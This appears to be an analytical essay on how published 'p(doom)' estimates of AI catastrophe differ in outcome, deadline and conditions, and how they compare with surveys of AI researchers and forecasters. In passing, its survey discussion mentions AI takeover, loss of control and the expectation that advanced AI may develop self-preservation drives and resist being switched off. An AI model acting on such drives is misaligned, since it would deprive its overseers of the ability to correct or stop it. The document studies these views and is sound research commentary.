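### How much of it has to be AI's fault?

People also disagree about when AI counts as the cause of the outcome in a p(doom). If a president starts a nuclear war on the advice of an AI system, some people would count it as doom from AI and others would blame the president.

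*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post criticising a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a separate figure for each kind of cause. It gives a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. A list would probably include only the 2.6%, because only that figure is labelled "p(doom)". But somebody who counts misuse as doom would want a total of up to about 11%, which is four times as high.

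There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of. One reader who replied to Christiano's breakdown gave 31% for doom and 36% for things being fine, and kept the remaining 33% for a future that doesn't fit any of the categories. If the reader had to divide that 33% between doom and fine in the same proportion as the rest, the 31% would become 46%. Most people are never asked how their estimate treats outcomes they haven't thought of.

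### By when

Toby Ord's 10% covers roughly a century, ending in 2120, while Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for a decade. The two estimates look similar on a list that leaves out deadlines.

A simple way to compare estimates with different deadlines is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of doom is 10% in each decade, the chance of surviving all ten decades of a century is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. The chance of doom over the century is then about 65%.

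The calculation also works backwards. If the chance of surviving the whole century is 90%, the chance of surviving each decade must be the tenth root of 0.9, or about 99%. Ord's figure therefore comes to about 1% per decade. In general, if P is the probability for one period and n is the number of periods:

1 − P(all n periods) = (1 − P)ⁿ

The table below applies this to Ord's 10%, to a 10% chance per decade, and to the belief that Gowers mentions.

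| Statement | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in a century | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% in a decade | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30% in five years | 7% | 51% | 99.9% |

Globaia uses the same formula to compare AI with other dangers. AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100. Spread over 75 years, this is about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the 1 in 10,000 that Globaia gives as the tolerated risk for an existing dam. Globaia doesn't convert a well-known 10% estimate from a survey of AI researchers, because the survey question had no deadline. Most entries on Wikipedia's list have no deadline either.

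A deadline can affect readers' practical decisions. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) went on to ask whether the writer should invest in a pension, and the line below it put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%. If the 10% covered a decade instead, with the same risk each year, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%, which is still alarming but makes a stronger case for the pension.

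### Why the yearly risk isn't really constant

Most people on these lists are worried about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they expect little risk before those systems arrive and a lot around the time they do. If all goes well then, the risk may be small afterwards. Assuming a constant risk therefore describes their views poorly, though it works reasonably well for asteroids, because an asteroid is about as likely to hit in 2040 as in 2090.

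Irving (2026) writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine whether humanity survives. Someone with that view might give nearly the same p(doom) by 2040 as by 2120.

The risks in different years aren't independent either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that aligning superintelligence is too hard for humans. They expect everyone to die within a decade if it is, and to be safe for good if it isn't. Their p(doom) is then 10% for both the next decade and the next century. The formula would give 65% for the century, because it treats each decade as a separate 10% risk, while they think the whole risk depends on whether alignment is too hard.

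When a forecaster gives probabilities for two dates, a reader can see how much the yearly risk changes over time. Harford reports forecasts made by AI systems in a project that Tetlock is part of. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If the yearly risk were constant, 0.5% over the next four years would grow to about 3% by 2050. Both forecasts are upper limits, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the forecast yearly risk is higher in the later years.

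Whatever we assume about yearly risk, the probability of doom by a later date can't be lower than the probability by an earlier one. Ord's 10% by 2120 is therefore the most he could consistently have given for any earlier date.

Together with the rule about wider outcomes, this sometimes allows a fair comparison between figures with different outcomes and deadlines. The AI forecasters gave less than 5% for a billion deaths by 2050. Everyone dying by 2036 would also mean a billion deaths by 2050, so they must give that less than 5% too. Hubinger gives it more than 10%, so he and the forecasters do disagree.

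No such comparison is possible with Amodei's 25%. Its outcome is wider than Hubinger's, but nobody knows its deadline.

### Deadlines without a date

Some estimates have a deadline that depends on when a certain kind of AI arrives. Two of Christiano's main figures cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2045 and kills most people in 2054, the event he gave a 20% chance will have happened within his deadline, but too late for a forecast that ends in 2050. Shane Legg's 5–50% similarly covered the year after something like human-level AI.

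Wikipedia lists podcast host Lex Fridman's p(doom) as 10%. According to a footnote in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, he apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future, however distant. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that chance would be close to 100%, because even a tiny risk adds up over enough years. Someone who gives 10% with no deadline must therefore believe that the danger will fade.

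Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% in a podcast interview, and in the same interview put the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore accounts for at least three quarters of his p(doom).

Christiano might be about twice as worried as Buterin about extinction by 2050, or no more worried. Buterin's estimate is at least 9%. Christiano's is probably below 20%, the figure he gave for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI. Wikipedia lists 50% for Christiano and only the 12% figure for Buterin, which makes Christiano look four times as worried.

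### If humans build superintelligence

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now has the same job at Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. His entry on Wikipedia is 50%, with a footnote that this applies if humans create superintelligence. Anyone who wants to compare it with an estimate that has no "if" needs to know how likely superintelligence is. For any date T:

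P(doom by T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(doom | superintelligence by T) + P(doom by T without superintelligence)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first part of the sum covers futures in which superintelligence arrives by the date and causes doom. The last part covers futures in which it doesn't arrive by then and something weaker causes doom, for example when terrorists use an ordinary AI system to design a virus.

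To use this with Irving's 50%, take 2036 as the date and assume a 1% chance that weaker AI kills everyone by then if superintelligence hasn't arrived. The answer depends mainly on the chance of arrival:

- If superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving by 2036, the total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 45%.
- If it has a 30% chance of arriving by 2036, the total is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 16%.

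Both slightly overstate the risk by 2036, because superintelligence could arrive in 2035 and kill everyone in 2040.

The 90% is probably closer to Irving's own view. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026), a summary of an interview from June 2026, reports that Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he readily accepts that it could take 10–20 years and hopes it will. The 30% would fit someone who is convinced by Irving about the danger but not the timing. The resulting 16% would then be that person's estimate, and it would be wrong to list it under Irving's name.

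Irving may not have meant his 50% as a conditional estimate. Wikipedia cites a post on X for it, but in his essay for TIME on 3 October 2026, Irving unconditionally gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because people develop AI that is smarter than humans. The two versions would be almost the same for someone who is nearly sure that superintelligence is coming, so Irving may not have thought the difference worth explaining. For a reader who isn't sure, it could be the difference between 50% and 16%.

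Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner listed at 20% on Wikipedia, factored the chance that human-level AI arrives into his estimate. According to the footnote, one of his inputs was a 50% probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade. If all of the 20% comes from cases where it does, his estimate given human-level AI is 40%. On the list, Irving looks two and a half times as worried as Bengio, but most of the gap arises because Irving's number assumes that superintelligence is built and Bengio's includes the chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive. The comparison is still rough, because human-level AI isn't the same as superintelligence.

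The equation also shows why a low number can be hard to interpret. One forum reader understood the AI researcher Joshua Achiam to put the chance of misaligned AI killing all humans by 2032 at about one in a million, and asked whether this was because he didn't expect human-level AI by then or thought such AI couldn't take over. Someone whose estimate is that low only because of the date might give 30% for 2060, while someone who thinks a takeover is impossible would still give one in a million.

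The equation needs the same outcome and date throughout. Ord's 10% and 20% differ on both, so the one-half chance of arrival that reconciles them is only a rough guess at what he believed. The 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, while the 20% is the chance that humanity fails to survive and stay in charge of its future if something more intelligent is created this century.

### If nobody works on safety

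Rohin Shah has three rows in the table by AI Impacts:

- 10% in 2019, for things with AI not going well if longtermists, who give priority to the far future, do no additional safety research
- 5% in 2020, for an existential risk caused by AI
- 33–70% in 2021, for human extinction if "literally no one" tries to address the problems with AI

Without the descriptions, Shah seems to have become less worried in 2020 and more worried in 2021. The descriptions show that the figures are consistent with his views staying the same, because his figure is higher the less safety work he assumes. His highest figure is for extinction, even though that is the narrowest outcome and only one of the ways AI could fail to go well.

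Adam Gleave's three figures, all from 2019, show the same thing more clearly, because only the amount of safety work changes. They fall from 60–70% with no safety work to 10–20% in the best case, so his answer depends more on what other people do than on any fact about AI he could look up. AI Impacts words the outcome he was estimating as AI causing "a significant risk of harm". Such a risk could exist without any harm following, so a compiler shouldn't compare his middle figure of 30–40% with Shah's 5% and conclude that he is at least six times as worried.

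The condition makes less difference to the estimate of Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In 2023 he gave an 80% chance that humanity would not survive the next 50 years, and more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. An estimate of 80% has little room to rise, but the small difference still suggests that Critch either expects little from such an effort or doubts that it will happen.

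The condition "if nobody tries" is hard to define. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, and told a reader that it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. He added that he wasn't sure this scenario was fully coherent. For example, a company that stops its model from lying to customers is improving its product and also doing a little safety work. It's unclear whether this would still happen in a world without safety efforts.

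When a person gives several figures that assume different amounts of safety work, it's best to list the one that takes into account the work they expect people to do, if there is one, because only that figure is a forecast of what will actually happen. AI Impacts marks Shah's 5% and Gleave's 30–40% as figures of this kind. The other figures belong in a note, where readers can use them to see how much the person thinks safety work can achieve.

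### Did Scott Aaronson change his mind?

Scott Aaronson gave 2% in 2023 and 5–50% in 2026. He may have become more worried, or the later number may answer a broader question. He wrote enough about the 2% to mostly settle which explanation is right.

The number began as a misreading of something Scott Aaronson wrote early in 2023. He said he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he called this his "Faust parameter". Some readers mistook this limit on acceptable risk for his estimate of the danger from AI, and one of them asked why it was so low.

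In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Aaronson wrote that his estimate depended crucially on how the question was phrased. He gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role" in human extinction. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century at far more than 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe because it would soon be involved in everything. He also gave a similar or even higher probability that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, but no list mentions that estimate.

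Within days, Astral Codex Ten listed Aaronson's estimate as "2%". It noted that Holden Karnofsky's figure was for "a somewhat related question", but included no such note for Aaronson's.

That December, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson described the 2% differently, as his figure for the classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine destroys everyone while pursuing some pointless goal, such as making paperclips. He joked that his "rigorous Bayesian methodology" was to take the geometric mean (about 2%) of 50%, which his friends who worry about AI would consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends would. He added that he had a "much higher" probability for an existential catastrophe in which AI was causally involved in some way.

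His October 2026 entry covers almost exactly that broader question. According to Wikipedia's footnote, the 5–50% estimate depends on the definition of doom and includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI playing a causal role.

Nearly all of the apparent jump in Aaronson's estimate comes from the changed question. On the broad question, he said "much higher" than 2% in 2023 and later gave a range that ends at 50%. He might have said 50% in 2023 too, so this isn't evidence of a change. On the narrow question, he said 2% in 2023. If the 5% at the bottom of his new range is for the narrowest definition, that estimate has risen by three percentage points. If the whole range is for the broad question, his narrow estimate may not have changed.

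Aaronson has seen things since 2023 that could worry him more. On 7 October 2026, he wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, about the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI had released the day before (Aaronson, 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards for as long as he had known her. But we can't infer from his amazement at what AI can prove how likely he thinks it is to kill anyone. To find out whether he has changed his mind, somebody would have to ask him the March 2023 question again in the same words.

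### Six entries restated

The table below gives one figure for each of six people. A blank means that the source doesn't give that detail, and a compiler should leave it blank instead of filling in what people usually mean.

| Person and figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 5–50% (2026) | Humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role | | |
| Amodei, 25% (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | | |
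| Christiano, 46% (2023) | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | People do their best to prevent it |
| Irving, 50% (2026) | Everyone dies | | Humans build superintelligence |
| Ord, 10% (2020) | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | |
| Shah, 33–70% (2021) | Human extinction | | Nobody tries to address the problems with AI |

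## Who gets on the lists, and how they compare with surveys

The 39 people on Wikipedia's list aren't a representative sample of AI researchers or any other group, because volunteers add people as they come across them. The list includes the streamer Destiny, who gave his p(doom) in an interview, but not Joseph Carlsmith, who worked out his in six published steps. Nate Soares, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, who work on AI safety and have given figures, are also missing.

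### How people get an entry

People usually get on these lists only after someone asks them for a p(doom) in public, which happens often to podcast guests but rarely to ordinary AI researchers. At least 15 of the 39 entries on Wikipedia's list cite a podcast or video, and none cites a peer-reviewed paper.

Four of those entries come from *Doom Debates*, an online interview show about the risk of AI catastrophe. Its host, Liron Shapira, got estimates of 85% from Andrew Critch, 12% from Vitalik Buterin, 5% from Destiny, and 85% from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic. Duvenaud's number is in the title of his episode, so an editor could find it without watching. Researchers who find the whole subject silly are unlikely to go on the show, though Shapira clearly doesn't invite only people who expect doom.

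The person then has to answer with a number. Lex Fridman's 10% comes from his interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who has no entry. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His entry didn't change because he gave no number.

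Asking for a number leaves out people who think any number would be meaningless, and their views may well differ from those of the people who answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who think speculation about future catastrophes distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Someone who believes this has little reason to offer a p(doom). Wikipedia's editors made an exception for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis by turning their words into ">0%", but they would probably not do the same for a little-known researcher.

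Giving a clear number in a newspaper may not be enough to get someone on the list. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Nanda has no entry, although Evan Hubinger, who gave nearly the same estimate, does. Joshua Achiam's estimate of one in a million is also missing and would be among the lowest on the list, so the omissions don't all favour one side.

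Finally, the person has to give the number in public, where people may speak differently. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, some insiders' published figures are lower than their private estimates. A commenter on the forum post *existential risk from ai survey results* similarly suggested that publicity might favour lower estimates. Publicity can also push estimates up, because the head of a safety organisation who gave 0.1% might struggle to explain why anyone should fund it.

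Some media outlets choose people for their lists based on their answers. The full headline of Zeteo's article describes its nine experts as "warning it could kill us all very soon", which rules out any expert who thinks AI won't.

### Who the 39 people are

The table below puts each person on Wikipedia's list in one group, according to what they are best known for.

| Group | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
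| AI safety researchers and advocates | 14 | Christiano, Critch, Duvenaud, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Irving, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, Leike, Tegmark, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky |
| Company founders, executives and investors | 10 | Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Buterin, Hassabis, Legg, Mann, Mostaque, Musk, Shear |
| Journalists, writers and broadcasters | 6 | Destiny, Fridman, Mowshowitz, Newton, Roose, Silver |
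| AI researchers best known for other work | 3 | Bengio, Hinton, LeCun |
| Other computer scientists and engineers | 3 | 15, Aaronson, Booch |
| Philosophers | 2 | MacAskill, Ord |
| Former government officials | 1 | Khan |

Some people could go in a different row. Shane Legg is a researcher as well as a founder, and Duvenaud and David Krueger are both professors of machine learning. Moving all three to the row for AI researchers would double its total to six, which is still fewer than one in six of the people listed.

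Thirteen people have figures entirely at or above 50%, and eleven of them are in the safety group. The other two are Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The list would look much less alarming with five safety people instead of fourteen. This doesn't mean the safety group is wrong. People may go into safety because they are already worried, or become worried from studying the subject, and the list can't show which is more common.

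Ordinary working researchers are the scarcest group on the list. Thousands of people publish papers on translation, robotics or medical imaging, but almost none are famous enough for an editor to notice their views. Lina Khan, a former competition regulator, seems to be the only woman on the list. Nobody on it is known for work in China, which has some of the world's leading AI companies.

### One question for thousands of researchers

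A survey avoids many of these problems because everyone in a known group gets the same question at about the same time. AI Impacts ran the best-known one in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses, so about 15% of recipients took part.

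Each researcher got one of the first three extinction questions in the table below, chosen at random. Nearly all of them also got the fourth, for which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What the respondents judged | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
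| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The means were higher, at 16.2% for the first question and 14.4% for the third, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

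On Wikipedia's list, 24 of the 39 entries are entirely above 5%, so most people on the list are more worried than the typical researcher in the survey. This is despite the survey question covering severe disempowerment as well as extinction, while some people on the list meant only extinction.

The second row of the table looks like a mistake. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a specific danger may make it easier to imagine. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because most people answer in round numbers. When 47% of respondents give at least 10%, the median is 5%, and when 51% do, it jumps to 10%. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points could be due to chance.

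The 10% that Nolan compared with Hubinger's estimate came from the 2022 version of this question, which only 162 people answered.

Wording made a much bigger difference when AI Impacts asked about dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why occupations should take 69 years longer.

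The median respondent also gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession two years after it could beat them at every task. Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *AI Impacts Survey* that such machines would already be vastly better on the first day. Answers like these suggest that many researchers hadn't worked out how their beliefs fit together, and their 5% for extinction may be no more carefully considered.

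Scientific American criticised the survey on different grounds, arguing that asking about the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A person who had never considered the possibility might feel that 0% is arrogant and write 5% instead. AI Impacts tries to limit this by asking half of the respondents about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before mentioning extinction.

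AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The organisation's website describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists the 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. Articles still quote the 2023 results as if they were current, although those researchers answered less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

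A public event at Harvard University shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. The organisers gave the audience a question adapted from the first one in the table, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Some of the gap may come from small changes to the question and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are probably already more worried than most, as are many people who volunteer a p(doom) online.

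### The people who didn't answer

Nobody knows how the 85% of researchers who didn't answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey would have responded. If they ignored the email because they were busy, their absence hardly matters, but if they did so because they think AI risk is nonsense, the 5% median is too high.

Over a decade ago, Müller and Bostrom sent the 100 most-cited AI researchers a letter about their survey, which they reproduce in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied, and asked recipients to take part "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

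AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, defends the 2023 results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known they would be asked about extinction. Respondents also received $50, which gave people who didn't care about the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the word "extinction".

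The best evidence in the FAQ comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace looked at them separately, and their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. If worried people had pushed the overall result up by answering in large numbers, this group's median should have been lower.

A calculation shows how strong the bias would need to be. Let s be the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and suppose that such people were k times as likely to take part as everyone else. Their share of all the researchers on the mailing list is then:

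s / (s + k(1 − s))

For the first question in the table, s is 0.47. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the median would probably fall below 5%, but the formula implies that about 23% of the field would still see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' announcement of the results thought a threefold effect was implausible.

Women responded to the survey at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was higher than other respondents'. Wikipedia's list underrepresents this group even more, so adding researchers from Asia might well make it more pessimistic.

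In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said they disliked the likely effects of such research, such as campaigns to slow down AI. Twelve replies are far too few to show how common this is, but they confirm that some researchers stay away because of their opinions.

### What does 5% mean to someone who has never thought about it?

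The 5% from people who had hardly considered the subject helps show that enthusiasts didn't distort the survey. It also raises doubt about the number, because someone who has never thought about extinction from AI can write "5" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

In one experiment, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them for a probability in the form "1 in X". The FAQ reports that the answers for extinction were nearly a million times lower than those in the usual format. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that this has happened only once as far as she knows, and that somebody who means a tiny probability would naturally write 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This is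 some reassurance, but an estimate that can change so much with the format isn't firm.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much researchers know about the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Despite the title, he didn't ask for their p(doom). He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers fell into two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that humans can control and always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

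Most of the respondents knew little about AI safety. Field asked them about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. His abstract overstates this by reporting that only 21% had heard of it, when in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or very well.

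People who knew more about the research tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The cause could also run the other way, because someone who finds the idea of AI takeover ridiculous has no reason to learn its vocabulary. Field's own experiment gives this some support. He had each participant read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages can't teach much, but they might have had more effect if ignorance were the main reason for skepticism.

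Agreement with a statement can be hard to interpret too. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger is real and that other people exaggerate it. But campaigners and sceptics could each accurately quote only the figure that suits them.

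### When nobody mentions extinction

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

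The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% in the AI Impacts survey is the probability that the median respondent gave, so the two figures neither contradict nor support each other. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, and some of those people may have had a takeover in mind.

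The UCL team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. The answers to its open question are good evidence of what comes to mind first, and they suggest that p(doom) lists give a misleading impression of what researchers spend their time worrying about. But the answers can't show how likely researchers think extinction is.

Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had a special ability to foresee the future. AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%. The UCL team gives 7.6%, but this includes people who started the survey and didn't finish it. The analysis used 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited.

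A survey from autumn 2026 asked about policy instead, and more than half of the AI researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted a good deal in three years, but the questions are too different to show how much.

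### Superforecasters and experts

Most surveys take a few minutes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller group to do far more work in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts on their own, then argued about them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. They forecast whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a question with a clear outcome and deadline. Grace and colleagues give the results for each group.

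| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. But the confidence intervals, which show how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people, are wide. There were 88 superforecasters, only 15 general existential risk experts, and 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biology combined. The AI experts' interval overlaps slightly with the superforecasters', so the true gap could be much smaller or much larger than eightfold.

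A typical superforecaster's estimate would be among the lowest on Wikipedia's list. Only Marc Andreessen, Grady Booch and Yann LeCun are clearly lower, though the person listed as "15", who gives "<1%", might be too. No one is on the list because of a forecasting record, except perhaps the statistician Nate Silver, who became famous for predicting elections and gives 5–10%.

The tournament's figures are also lower than the AI Impacts survey's, partly because they cover a narrower outcome. A world in which AI permanently takes control and leaves people alive would count in the survey but not in the tournament.

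### Do famous insiders know something?

Surveys have a weakness too, because they count everyone's answer equally. Imagine a survey of 1,000 researchers in which 20 have worked with powerful unreleased models and seen something that raised their estimate to 40%. The other 980 haven't seen it and give 5%. The median is 5% and the mean is 5.7%, so a reader would hardly notice the only people with the relevant information. A list that gives the 40% estimate of one of the 20 by name would be more useful, provided the reader knows why that person is worth listening to.

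There is some evidence that people inside the leading companies hold different views from people outside them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities.

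The company researchers may be less sceptical because they have seen better models. But people who expect explosive progress are also more likely to want a job at a company that is trying to achieve it, and once there they work with colleagues who expect it too. They may also own shares that would become very valuable if they were right. Interviews at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. It would help to know whether the same people's expectations changed after they joined a company or saw a new model.

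The argument applies only to the people on Wikipedia's list who currently work for a leading AI company or sit on its board, about ten of the 39. Even for them, an old estimate such as Legg's from 2011 or Christiano's from 2023 can't contain information about today's unreleased models. A new estimate from Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, could reflect models the public hasn't seen, and readers could learn more if he explained what had changed his mind.

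## Averages, rankings and page design

Wikipedia gives no average for its 39 entries, but anyone can copy the column into a spreadsheet and calculate one. They first have to choose a single number for each entry like "10–25%" or ">80%", which a spreadsheet can't average.

The calculation below uses the list as it stood on 5 December 2026. It drops "more than", "less than" and "about", so Dan Hendrycks's ">80%" becomes 80% and Sam Altman's ">0%" becomes 0%. It replaces each range with its midpoint, so Dario Amodei's 10–25% becomes 17.5%. For Geoffrey Hinton, who has two figures, it uses the first, 10–20%.

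| Midpoint | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Altman, Andreessen, Booch, Hassabis | 4 |
| 0.01% | LeCun | 5 |
| 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 5% | Destiny, Mann, Newton | 9 |
| 5.5% | MacAskill | 10 |
| 7.5% | Silver | 11 |
| 10% | Fridman, Hubinger, Ord, Roose | 15 |
| 12% | Buterin | 16 |
| 15% | Hinton, Khan, Musk | 19 |
| 17.5% | Amodei | 20 |
| 20% | Bengio | 21 |
| 27.5% | Aaronson, Legg, Shear | 24 |
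| 50% | Christiano, Irving, Karnofsky, Leike, Mostaque | 29 |
| 70% | Mowshowitz | 30 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo, Krueger | 32 |
| 80% | Hendrycks | 33 |
| 85% | Critch, Duvenaud | 35 |
| 90% | Leahy, Tegmark | 37 |
| 95% | Yudkowsky | 38 |
| 99.95% | Yampolskiy | 39 |

With 39 people, the median is the 20th figure, which is Amodei's 17.5%. The midpoints add up to about 1,341, and dividing by 39 gives a mean of 34.4%.

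The answers change if we use the low or high end of each range instead:

| Figure used for ranges | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 10% | 29.6% |
| Midpoint | 17.5% | 34.4% |
| High end | 20% | 39.2% |

One person could report the average p(doom) on this list as 10% and another as 39%, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

The compiler also has to choose between Hinton's two figures. More than 50% is his independent impression, based on his own reasoning alone, and 10–20% is his estimate after giving weight to other people's views. If we count him as 50%, he leaves the group at 15%, Amodei drops to 19th and Yoshua Bengio becomes the 20th person, so the median of the midpoints rises to 20% without any change in Hinton's views. The mean rises by less than one percentage point.

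Some other corrections make little difference. The entries for Altman, Demis Hassabis, Holden Karnofsky, Yann LeCun and Jan Leike may not be estimates. Without them, the median of the 34 remaining midpoints is 18.75% and the mean is 36.5%. Three of the five are at the bottom of the list and two are at 50%, so their effects roughly cancel out.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which involves multiplying the numbers instead of adding them. It doesn't work here, because Marc Andreessen's 0% alone would make the average for the whole list 0%.

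### Why none of these is "the experts' estimate"

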